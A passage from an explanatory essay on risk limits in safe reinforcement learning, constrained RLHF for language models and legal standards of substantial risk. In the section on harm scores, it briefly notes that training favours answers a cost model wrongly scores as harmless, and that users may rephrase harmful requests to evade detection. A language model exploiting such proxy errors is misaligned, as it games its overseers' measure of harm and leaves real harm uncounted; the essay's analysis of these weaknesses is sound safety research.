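V(x) is the estimated future safety cost from state x, A(x, u) is how much action u would change that cost, and α is the tolerated level. In the simplest case, F leaves its input unchanged. If α is 0.01 and V is 0.004, an action may raise the cost by at most 0.006. If V is 0.013, the action must lower the cost by at least 0.003.

Chen and colleagues report almost no violations during training in simulation. In two tasks with real robots, their method had 65 percent fewer violations than existing methods. But the filter learns its estimates by trial and error alongside the policy, so it is probably least reliable at the start of training, when it matters most.

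### A risk limit with a confidence level

Mitta and colleagues let the agent take some risk, and they state the permitted risk and the required confidence separately. Their agent keeps a count of the outcomes of each action in each state. Before it acts, it uses the counts to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can after the first one. It also estimates the variance of that figure, and combines the two using Cantelli's inequality:

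upper estimate of risk = mean + √(variance × C / (1 − C))

The agent considers only actions whose upper estimate of risk, at the required confidence C, is within the risk limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

Suppose the courier starts with a count of one accident and one safe trip by road, which represents complete ignorance, and then makes 998 safe trips. Its mean estimate of the accident risk is now 0.1 percent per trip. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper estimate of 0.4 percent at 90 percent confidence and 1.1 percent at 99 percent confidence. With a risk limit of 1 percent, the courier may use the road at 90 percent confidence but not at 99 percent. These upper estimates are conservative, since an exact calculation gives 0.23 and 0.46 percent.

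In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a bridge on a grid. On each move it had a 4 percent chance of slipping in a random direction. It could detect unsafe squares up to two steps away, and it estimated its risk over the next two moves. The starting counts represented its initial information about slipping. The results are averages over ten agents.

| Starting knowledge | Risk limit | Runs | Runs ending in an unsafe state |
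|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 54.2 (11%) |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 (28%) |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 0.5 (0.1%) |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 (2.9%) |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 (0.2%) |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 990.5 (66%) |

The stricter limit led to more failures among agents that started with no knowledge. Near an unsafe square, every action seemed to carry more than a 1 percent risk, so the agent chose the one that seemed least risky. At first this choice was random, but if nothing bad happened, the agent repeated it. One agent kept choosing to stay on a square near the danger until it slipped off.

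At the 1 percent limit, agents with rough knowledge did better than agents with accurate knowledge. They overestimated the chance of slipping in any one wrong direction, putting it at 6.25 percent when it was actually 1 percent, so they kept further from the edge. With accurate knowledge, 2.9 percent of runs failed under the 1 percent limit because it covered only the next two moves, not the whole run.

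The confidence level also provides a weaker guarantee than it appears to. The mean and variance are approximations, and C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so in familiar states the agent relies on the mean alone.

### Updates that start safe and stay nearly safe

Another approach is to start with a policy that is already within the limit and control how far each update can move it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, give a recent example. Let V be the policy's harm minus the limit, so that the policy is permitted when V ≤ 0. Each update chooses the change ξ to the policy's parameters that is closest to the best direction for reward, subject to

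αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

∇V·ξ is the predicted change in harm, the last term allows for error in that prediction, and the positive constants α and β set how cautious the update is. If the designer knows V and its gradient exactly and the step size h is small enough, the new V is at most (1 − αh) times the old one.

Suppose αh is 0.1 and the courier causes an expected 0.008 injuries a day against a limit of 0.01. One update can raise expected injuries by at most a tenth of the remaining margin, to 0.0082. In the earlier example, by contrast, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) went straight to the limit. If the courier starts above the limit, the excess shrinks by at least a tenth per update.

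In practice, the designer has to estimate V and its gradient from sample runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts within the limit will, with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, never exceed it by more than a margin c̄ over K updates. Here δ̄ is the permitted chance that the estimates at one update are too inaccurate, so 1 − Kδ̄ is a confidence level. V can itself be a probability of harm, such as the chance of a collision.

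With 1,000 updates and 95 percent confidence overall, δ̄ has to be 0.00005. If it were 0.001, the guaranteed probability would be zero. The margin c̄ combines sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, and systematic error in the estimates, which doesn't. The number of runs needed for each update is at least

2B² ln(4/δ̄) / ε²

where ε is the permitted sampling error and B is the largest value that one run can contribute to the estimate of V. If the courier's limit is on the probability of an accident, B is at most 1. Keeping ε to a tenth of a percentage point then takes about 23 million simulated days per update. A similar condition for the gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters. The proof assumes that harm changes smoothly with the parameters and that some update always satisfies the constraint.

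Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl while keeping its body within set heights. A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The team trained each policy five times.

On the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and earned about the same reward. A fixed penalty did about as well when its size was right, but the right size varied from task to task. On the real drone, the trained policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. All the learning took place in simulation, so the hardware experiments tested only finished policies.

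The paper reports that its experiments used fewer runs and larger steps than its proof requires, and that there is no tight bound on the systematic error. Directly limiting the probability of a violation also tended to stall learning, probably because the yes-or-no signal carries too little information. The experiments instead used a limit on summed cost, which implies roughly the same probability limit by Boole's inequality.

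Vignola and colleagues let an agent learn on real hardware. Their method, published in May, samples many models of the environment from a Gaussian process and corrects them as data arrive. For each run, it picks a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin in every sampled model. The run must also be informative enough, and the method stops exploring when no safe policy would produce such a run.

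They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2ζ for a ζ that the designer chooses, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. A single run can still go over. The proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real environment, which holds with probability 1 − ζ if the number of samples M satisfies

M ≥ ln ζ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of variables describing the state, B bounds the error of the designer's initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With ζ = 0.05, n = 4, φ = 1 and B = 2, the designer needs about 490,000 sampled models. If B is 3, the number rises to about 11 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

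In two simulated balancing tasks, their agent stayed within the limit throughout training, while an agent that checked only the average model did not. They then tested the idea on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round an obstacle. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives, improved it on the track and stayed within its limit in all three trials. The race car version used a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the proof does not cover it.

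*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) is stricter and aims to keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether during training. It starts from a behaviour policy that is safe but need not be good. When the available actions are discrete, the learned policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value. An action that the behaviour policy never takes therefore keeps a probability of zero. A courier that learns from drivers who never used the bus lane won't use it either. But Lim and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring the behaviour policy is safe can be hard, and that a policy fitted to safe data may still reach unsafe states.

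### Why some knowledge has to come first

All these methods rely on something that the agent did not learn for itself.

| Method | What it controls during learning | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Chance of being able to return | A sound belief about the possible environments |
| SafeOpt | Whether any tested setting is unsafe | Safe starting settings, L, B and the noise level |
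| Murali and colleagues | Whether any visited state is unsafe | Safe starting states, L, the noise level and where each action leads |
| Shield | Whether the agent can enter an unsafe state | A model of everything relevant to safety |
| Mitta and colleagues | Estimated risk over the next few steps | Starting counts and a view of nearby dangers |
| Mestres and colleagues | Excess over the limit after each update | A starting policy within the limit, smoothness and enough runs |
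| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost of each run | A model with a known error bound and a policy that is safe in every environment within it |

Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can be certified as safe. For example, suppose exactly one of the courier's three routes is safe, the other two always injure someone, and the agent doesn't know which is which. However the agent chooses its first route, at least one route has a probability of one third or less of being chosen. If that route is the safe one, the first trip has at least a two-thirds chance of injuring someone. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because there are no data before the first trip. Staying at the depot helps only if the agent already knows that the depot is safe.

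The designer can supply the missing knowledge from a simulator, records of past trips or physical measurements, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that knowledge is. Smoothness also helps only between similar actions, so the agent can use tests at 10 km/h to judge whether 11 km/h is safe, but it can't use safe trips on the footpath to judge the bus lane. If it can learn about the bus lane only by driving there, an agent that needs proof of safety first will never use the lane, even if it is safe.

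## Risk limits in training language models

A language model can write something dangerous during training without hurting anyone, as long as only the people paid to label its answers read it. The methods in this section therefore mostly limit harm in the finished model's answers, not in those it writes during training.

In the terms of earlier sections, the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. A trajectory is one complete answer. The environment only adds each token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the prompts and the policy.

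Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune the model to imitate good answers, which gives them a reference model. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88 percent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the reference model.

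### Safe RLHF

Standard RLHF uses a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored the two separately and made harmlessness a constraint. They describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, and most later work builds on it.

Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, they ranked a detailed answer first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness.

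The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, whose score should be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Dai and colleagues wanted C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ −d

The margin d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two. The Lagrangian method sets the weight on cost, as in the courier example. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the training set.

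Human labellers judged the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to have given harmful answers on 53.08 percent of the test prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, this fell to 2.45 percent, and both human judges and GPT-4 also rated the answers as more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved both by less than Safe RLHF did.

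Researchers have since changed nearly every part of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces the reinforcement learning step with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

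The academic papers give no clear example of a leading developer training a model with a stated limit on harm, and they describe Meta's Llama 2 (2023) inconsistently. According to Dai and colleagues, Llama 2's approach requires developers to weight the scores by hand, much like a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2 once for combining two scores heuristically and once for using its safety model as a constraint.

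### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

The courier's cost counts injuries, so it is never negative, and a safe trip can't cancel out an accident. A learned cost can be negative, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although half its answers are harmful. With the same two scores, it would still meet the limit if two thirds were harmful.

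Markov's inequality, which turned the courier's limit on average cost into a limit on probability, doesn't apply when costs can be negative. A model can also move further below the limit by making harmless answers score as even more harmless, which doesn't protect anyone.

Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which counts only the part of each answer's cost above zero:

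maximise E[R] − λE[max(C, 0)]

An answer with a cost of −10 now contributes nothing, so it can't offset one with a cost of 5. The multiplier λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, and it never falls. In theory, this is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every answer, but some harmful answers remain because training is finite and λ has a ceiling.

The table shows results for two starting models. The cost model scored answers to one set of prompts, and GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set.

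| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | imitation only | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

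Both Safe RLHF models have average costs well below a limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of the second model's answers exceed it. For Alpaca, the two methods have similar average costs, but RePO produces less than half as many harmful answers. For Llama, RePO's average cost is also much lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting only the excess over the limit.

### Certifying the average

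Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the average itself is within the limit, because training only estimates it from samples. High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method in the 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a test:

1. Set aside some prompts that training will not use.
2. Train on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
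3. Run the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

With m reserved prompts, the upper bound is

mean cost + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the confidence level. Suppose s is 10 and there are 4,000 reserved prompts. At 90 percent confidence t is about 1.28, so the measured average has to be at least 0.2 below the limit.

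In 30 trials with a small model at that confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If it failed 10 percent of the time, the chance of 30 trials without a failure would be only 4 percent. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF at five limits, with only one trial at each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

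The 90 percent is a confidence level, not the share of a model's answers that are harmless. A model with the same figures as the Safe RLHF model in the table, an average cost of −12.5 and 9.4 percent harmful answers, would easily pass the test above. The guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

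### Training on the worst answers

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, as the goal of training instead of as a limit. Their method starts with whole batches of answers so that the model can learn from good ones. It then gradually discards the highest-scoring answers until each update uses only about the worst 20 to 40 percent.

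In one test, the small model GPT-2 had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, its average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Risk-averse training also reduced toxicity on two other sets of prompts. These figures are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't directly measure the worst answers, which the method targets. The method also sets no explicit limit on harm for the finished model to meet.

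The right tail size depends on the use. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, suggest a small tail for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. They train a single model that takes the tail size as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. They report that this model performs nearly as well as separate models trained for each size, and that building the setting into the model's parameters works more reliably than stating it in the prompt. This method also maximises a score and sets no limit.

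A 2026 method called RAD does set one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole range of costs with the reference model's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of answers does not exceed, so that Q(0.99) is the 99 percent value-at-risk. The constraint is

∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weights w determine which part of the range matters. Equal weights cover the whole range, while putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the CVaR.

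The cost model scored 55 percent of the reference model's answers as safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 97 percent for the CVaR version of RAD. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail. It was also less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 percent. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

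The RAD constraint counts only improvements in cost, not deterioration. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model would pass if the costs in the lower half of the range fell by 20 and those in the upper half rose by 5. Chittepu and colleagues note that the measure does not by itself show that the new model is better throughout, but they say that the deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training proceeds.

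### A chance constraint on getting worse

Fine-tuning a model can make it less safe, even when the training examples are harmless. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a chance constraint to prevent this while a model learns a new task by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning. They measure how much training lowers the model's probability of giving safe answers to 5,000 prompts. The constraint allows the probability to fall by more than a set amount, roughly a tenth, for at most 5 percent of those answers.

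For training, they replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp that is never lower than it. With x as the fall in the logarithm of an answer's probability, their settings reduce the constraint to

average of max(10x, 0) ≤ 0.05

This limits the average worsening to 0.005, so by Markov's inequality at most 5 percent of answers can worsen by more than 0.1. The method therefore enforces a strict limit on an average, but improvements can't offset deterioration, as in RePO. It controls each update in much the same way as Mestres and colleagues do for robots.

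To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on data in which half the examples were harmful, then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts. A classifier flagged between 34 and 79 percent of the answers as harmful, depending on the model and task. These rates were close to the models' rates before the harmful fine-tuning, which is what the method was designed to achieve. But an operator who read its 5 percent limit as a limit on the share of harmful answers would be badly wrong, because it applied to changes in the probability of 5,000 recorded answers.

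### Agents that act

All the methods above score one answer to one prompt. An AI agent that sends emails or runs code can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a limit for it would have to cover the whole trajectory. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes the average-cost limit in this direction, but for robots rather than software agents. It uses a learned simulator to train models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so the designer has to trust the simulator as well as the measure of harm.

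### From a harm score to real harm

In the courier example, a cost of 1 means that someone has been injured, but for a language model it means that another model scored some text as slightly harmful. The designer can infer little about the probability of injury from a limit on that score unless the score is accurate, the test prompts resemble real use, and the designer knows how often harmful text leads to harm.

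The scores are often wrong. The final cost model of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 85.83 percent of test answers as safe or harmful. Its error rate of about 14 percent is larger than most of the harm rates these methods are meant to control. The agreement rate on safety among the people who supplied the labels was 66.53 percent.

Training can make a cost model's errors matter more, because it favours any answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes generally between a "proxy reward", learned from people's preferences, and the "gold reward" that they really care about. RePO's training and first test used the same cost model, so that test could not reveal the cost model's errors. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures harm with a cost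 model from the Safe RLHF team, so an error in one model can affect several papers' results.

The limit may also be arbitrary. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt show only differences in cost, so the costs would fit the comparisons equally well if 10 were added to each. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to place zero at the boundary between safe and harmful. HC-RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons alone, so nothing in its training ties the certified limit of 0 to that boundary.

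The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the prompts and the judge. Reported rates for Safe RLHF models based on Alpaca-7B include 2.45 percent from human labellers, 9.4 percent from a cost model and 48.8 percent from GPT-4, each on different prompts. None of these experiments measured how often real users send such prompts or how often someone acts on a harmful answer and gets hurt, and a designer would need to know both to estimate the probability of injury from any of these rates.

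## What makes a risk substantial, and whether a number can say it

An operator who knew the exact probability of injury would still have to ask whether the risk was legally substantial. The Model Penal Code sets no figure, so the word's meaning comes from courts, official commentaries and juries.

### People v. Hall

On April 20, 1997, Nathan Hall, a ski lift operator at Vail, Colorado, finished his shift and skied toward the base of the mountain. He had raced in high school, where his coach taught skiers to stay in control. According to witness accounts in the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), he was heading straight down a bumpy slope, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance, about three times as fast as an expert skier he passed. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and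 Cobb died of a fractured skull.

Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, under a definition of recklessness that Colorado modelled on the Code's. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, and the county court found too little. It said Hall had skied "too fast for the conditions" but did not consider that dangerous enough. The district court agreed, holding that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", a threshold that skiing too fast does not meet.

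The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a court must assess both the likelihood of the harm and its magnitude, and that a risk can be substantial when its probability is well below 50 percent. The justices gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. A very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk, even if it is highly likely.

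The risk that Hall would kill someone was far smaller than one in six. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers on the mountain, and the justices accepted that the risk was "probably slight". They still held that a reasonable person could find it substantial, because Hall's speed and lack of control made a collision more likely and more severe.

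They also rejected the county court's description of what he did. A court can't describe conduct so generally that it leaves out what made the conduct dangerous. Installing a heater is normally safe, for example, but in a Connecticut case the installer had connected a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. Similarly, if the courier's accident rate is 1 in 1,000 across all road trips but 1 in 50 on ice with worn tyres, a court would want the second figure for a trip in those conditions. A designer who omits ice and tyres from the state description makes the same mistake as the county court.

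The ruling sent Hall to trial without deciding his guilt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, he was found guilty of criminally negligent homicide and sentenced to 90 days in jail, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Unlike reckless manslaughter, that offence does not require awareness of the risk, so the verdict suggests that the jury found the risk substantial but was not convinced that Hall knew about it.

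### Why the codes give no number

The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary explains why lawmakers thought precision impossible by quoting the reporter responsible for explaining the draft Model Penal Code. The reporter listed what a jury should weigh, including the degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. The jury must then decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation, and the reporter saw no way to state that judgment "that does not beg the question". Lawmakers who set a fixed probability would be making that decision before the jury had heard the case.

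Australia's federal Criminal Code defines recklessness similarly. Under section 5.4, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a substantial risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to them. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *5.4 Recklessness*, traces the idea to the Model Penal Code. It suggests that the drafters chose "substantial risk" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The term has to cover both murder and the most trivial federal offences.

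The officials are fairly certain that the harm does not have to be more likely than not. Courts in the state of Victoria once required it to be, but they dropped that requirement in 1993 when they decided a case of Russian roulette.

Beyond that point, the authorities disagree. Successive editions of *Howard's Criminal Law*, an Australian textbook, say the threshold depends on how socially acceptable the conduct is. If the conduct has no redeeming value, any risk above a "bare logical possibility" counts as substantial. Peter Gillies found that some cases required a probability of harm and others only a possibility. If the textbook is right, a designer can't choose one risk allowance even for one kind of injury, because a courier carrying blood to a hospital and a courier racing for fun would have different thresholds.

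### Likelihood and magnitude in the formal limits

The justices in *Hall* said that the likelihood and magnitude of harm both matter, but they did not say how to combine them. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) cites a definition of risk that multiplies the two, as a limit on expected harm does. The other formal limits combine them differently. The table compares three acts, counting a bruise as 1 unit of harm and a death as 1,000. CVaR is the average harm in the worst cases.

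| Act | Chance of any harm | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing the revolver with one loaded chamber in six | 16.7% | 167 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pushing through a queue, with a 90% chance of bruising someone | 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50 people | 0.01% | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |

Under a chance constraint on any harm, pushing through the queue is the worst of the three acts, which is the opposite of the court's view. The designer can correct this by limiting the probability of a death instead. But one death and 50 deaths then count the same, so the third act seems more than 1,600 times safer than the revolver.

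Expected cost ranks the risks as the court's examples suggest, but small costs add up. After 186 pushes through a queue, the total expected cost exceeds that of firing the revolver once, although nobody has been in danger of dying. In a manslaughter case, bruises would not count, because the risk has to be a risk of death. A designer can imitate this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, which constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) allow.

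CVaR rates the revolver as riskier than the possible disaster when calculated over the worst 1 percent of cases, but as less risky when calculated over the worst 0.1 percent. A jury could reasonably take either view after hearing the facts, whereas the designer has to choose the percentage beforehand. The designer also chose to count one death as 1,000 bruises, and both the expected cost and the CVaR depend on that figure.

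### Whose probability counts

Courts often treat the probability of harm as an objective fact, but Johnson describes two objections from criminal law theorists. If the calculation includes every fact about the world, the harm was either bound to happen or bound not to, so its probability is always 1 or 0. If it includes only what a reasonable person would know, someone has to decide what such a person would know. In one California case, two Presa Canario dogs killed a neighbour, and Johnson sees no principled way to settle what a reasonable person knows about the breed.

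Johnson finds an answer in the Code's phrase "the circumstances known to him". Knowledge has to be true and justified, so the jury should ignore the person's mistaken beliefs and any facts the person didn't know, then work out the probability from what remains. American courts already do something similar when they ask whether the facts known to a police officer justified a search.

Suppose the courier's operator wrongly believes that no buses run on Sundays and sends the robot down the bus lane. On Johnson's reading, the false belief doesn't change the risk, which is still the ordinary 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring 50 people. But someone who thinks the lane is empty isn't aware of that risk, so the operator is at most negligent.

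The Australian guide differs on the first step. A risk is substantial if a reasonable observer, who may know more than the defendant did, would have thought it substantial at the time. The defence can't rely on hindsight, even if it later turns out that the harm could never have happened. The prosecution must still prove that the defendant was aware of the risk.

A formal limit starts from the environment instead. Lu and Yi, for instance, define their chance constraint using transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Whether a policy meets the limit depends on the true probabilities, so a careful designer can break it with no way to find out. In practice, designers use estimates, but only as a guide to the true figure.

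The two approaches give different risks in the earlier example of the footbridge, which either always holds or collapses at the first crossing. The true probability of a collapse is 0 or 1, so sending the robot across either satisfies a 1 percent limit or breaks it. An operator who has inspected the bridge and is 99 percent sure it will hold knows only facts that support a 1 percent risk, and on Johnson's reading a jury would assess that risk.

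The legal probability therefore includes doubts that engineers report separately as a confidence level. Suppose an operator is 95 percent sure that the daily risk of an accident is at most 1 percent, and has no idea what the risk is if that limit is wrong. The overall daily chance of an accident could be as high as 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 percent. An operator who tells a court only the 1 percent figure may be leaving out most of the risk.

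### The accumulation argument

A probability also has to be stated for a particular unit of conduct, such as a trip or a day. The courier's risk by road is 1 in 1,000 per trip but 9.5 percent per day. The Australian guide gives the similar example of smokers, who may gamble with their lives in the long run but rarely gamble on the next cigarette killing them instantly. Philosophers have argued that this dependence on the unit makes any fixed threshold lead to a contradiction.

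*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised the problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts absolutely. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) sets out its example. Two skiers on different paths are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. It is right to kill a deliberate attacker but always wrong to kill an innocent person. Nobody can be sure whether the skiers know what they are doing.

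Suppose the theory forbids a shot if the chance that the target is innocent is above 10 percent, and each of the two skiers independently has a 9 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the threshold. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91² = 17.2 percent, so the theory forbids shooting both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, turns this into a general argument, which runs as follows:

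1. If the probability that an act does the forbidden kind of harm is above a threshold t, no benefit can justify it. If the probability is below t, a large enough benefit can.
2. Acts A and B each have a probability slightly below t and a very large benefit, and neither affects the other's risk or benefit. A is therefore permissible whether or not the person does B, and B is permissible whether or not the person does A.
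3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the person does the other, doing both is permissible.
4. Doing both A and B is therefore permissible.
5. The probability that at least one of them does the forbidden harm is above t, so by the first premise, doing both is not permissible.

The words "whether or not" in the third premise are essential. Huemer imagines a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if the technician cuts both. Each cut is permissible only without the other, so the premise doesn't apply. In the skiers' case, each shot has the same risk and benefit whatever happens to the other skier.

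A constrained agent has the structure that Huemer describes, since no amount of reward makes up for breaking the limit. The problem also arises with limits on expected harm. Two courier robots that each cause an expected 0.01 injuries a day meet a limit of 0.01 separately, but together they exceed it, with an expected 0.02.

### Putting the whole plan under one limit

Engineers can avoid the contradiction by applying the limit to the plan as a whole, as a joint chance constraint does. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) presents a planner that lets users limit the probability of a violation directly. With a joint limit of 1 percent a day, an eleventh road trip is permissible only if the courier skips one of the other ten. The second premise is then false, because whether a trip is permissible depends on the other trips in the plan.

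Huemer thinks this reply works only for small numbers of acts. Suppose t is 1 percent, and courts convict only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Even under this extremely cautious standard, if each of a million convictions carried that risk, courts would punish about ten innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one would be over 99.99 percent. A 1 percent limit on the whole series would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

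The courier's operator faces the same choice of scale. The table applies a 1 percent limit on the probability of an accident to a fleet of 100 robots, each making 100 deliveries a day. The robots use only the road and the footpath.

| What the 1% limit covers | Road trips allowed per year, whole fleet | Expected injuries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each trip | 3,650,000 | 3,650 |
| Each robot's day | 365,000 | 365 |
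| The whole fleet's day | 3,650 | 3.65 |
| Each robot's year | 1,000 | 1 |
| The whole fleet's year | 10 | 0.01 |

An operator could truthfully describe any of these as a 1 percent risk limit, yet the first allows 365,000 times as many injuries as the last. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one row over another. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) removes the choice of period by requiring the system to stay safe with a given probability over an endless run. For the courier, that would mean a total of ten road trips for the fleet, however long it operated.

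Huemer also asks whose acts the limit should cover. If it covers everyone's, each new courier company on the street reduces the risk the others may take, just as each jury would have to allow for the risks every other jury had taken. If it covers only one agent's, a juror who had already helped convict someone with a 4 percent chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence in the next trial than the other jurors do. A company could exploit a per-agent limit by splitting its fleet into 100 subsidiaries, each with its own 1 percent limit.

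The law also leaves open the unit over which to assess risk. In *Hall*, the justices looked at the particular descent, without averaging it with safer ones, and held it against Hall that he had skied out of control for some time and over a considerable distance. But their warning against general descriptions doesn't settle whether a court should assess one robot's trip or the decision to run the fleet for a year. With 365 injuries expected, the operator would be practically certain that the year's programme would injure someone, which under the Code would be knowledge, not just recklessness.

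### Other ways out

Tarsney rejects adding risks together. On his view, a strict moral rule applies to each choice separately, so if each shot is permissible, shooting both skiers is too. This corresponds to the limit in the table's first row, under which the courier can use the road all day.

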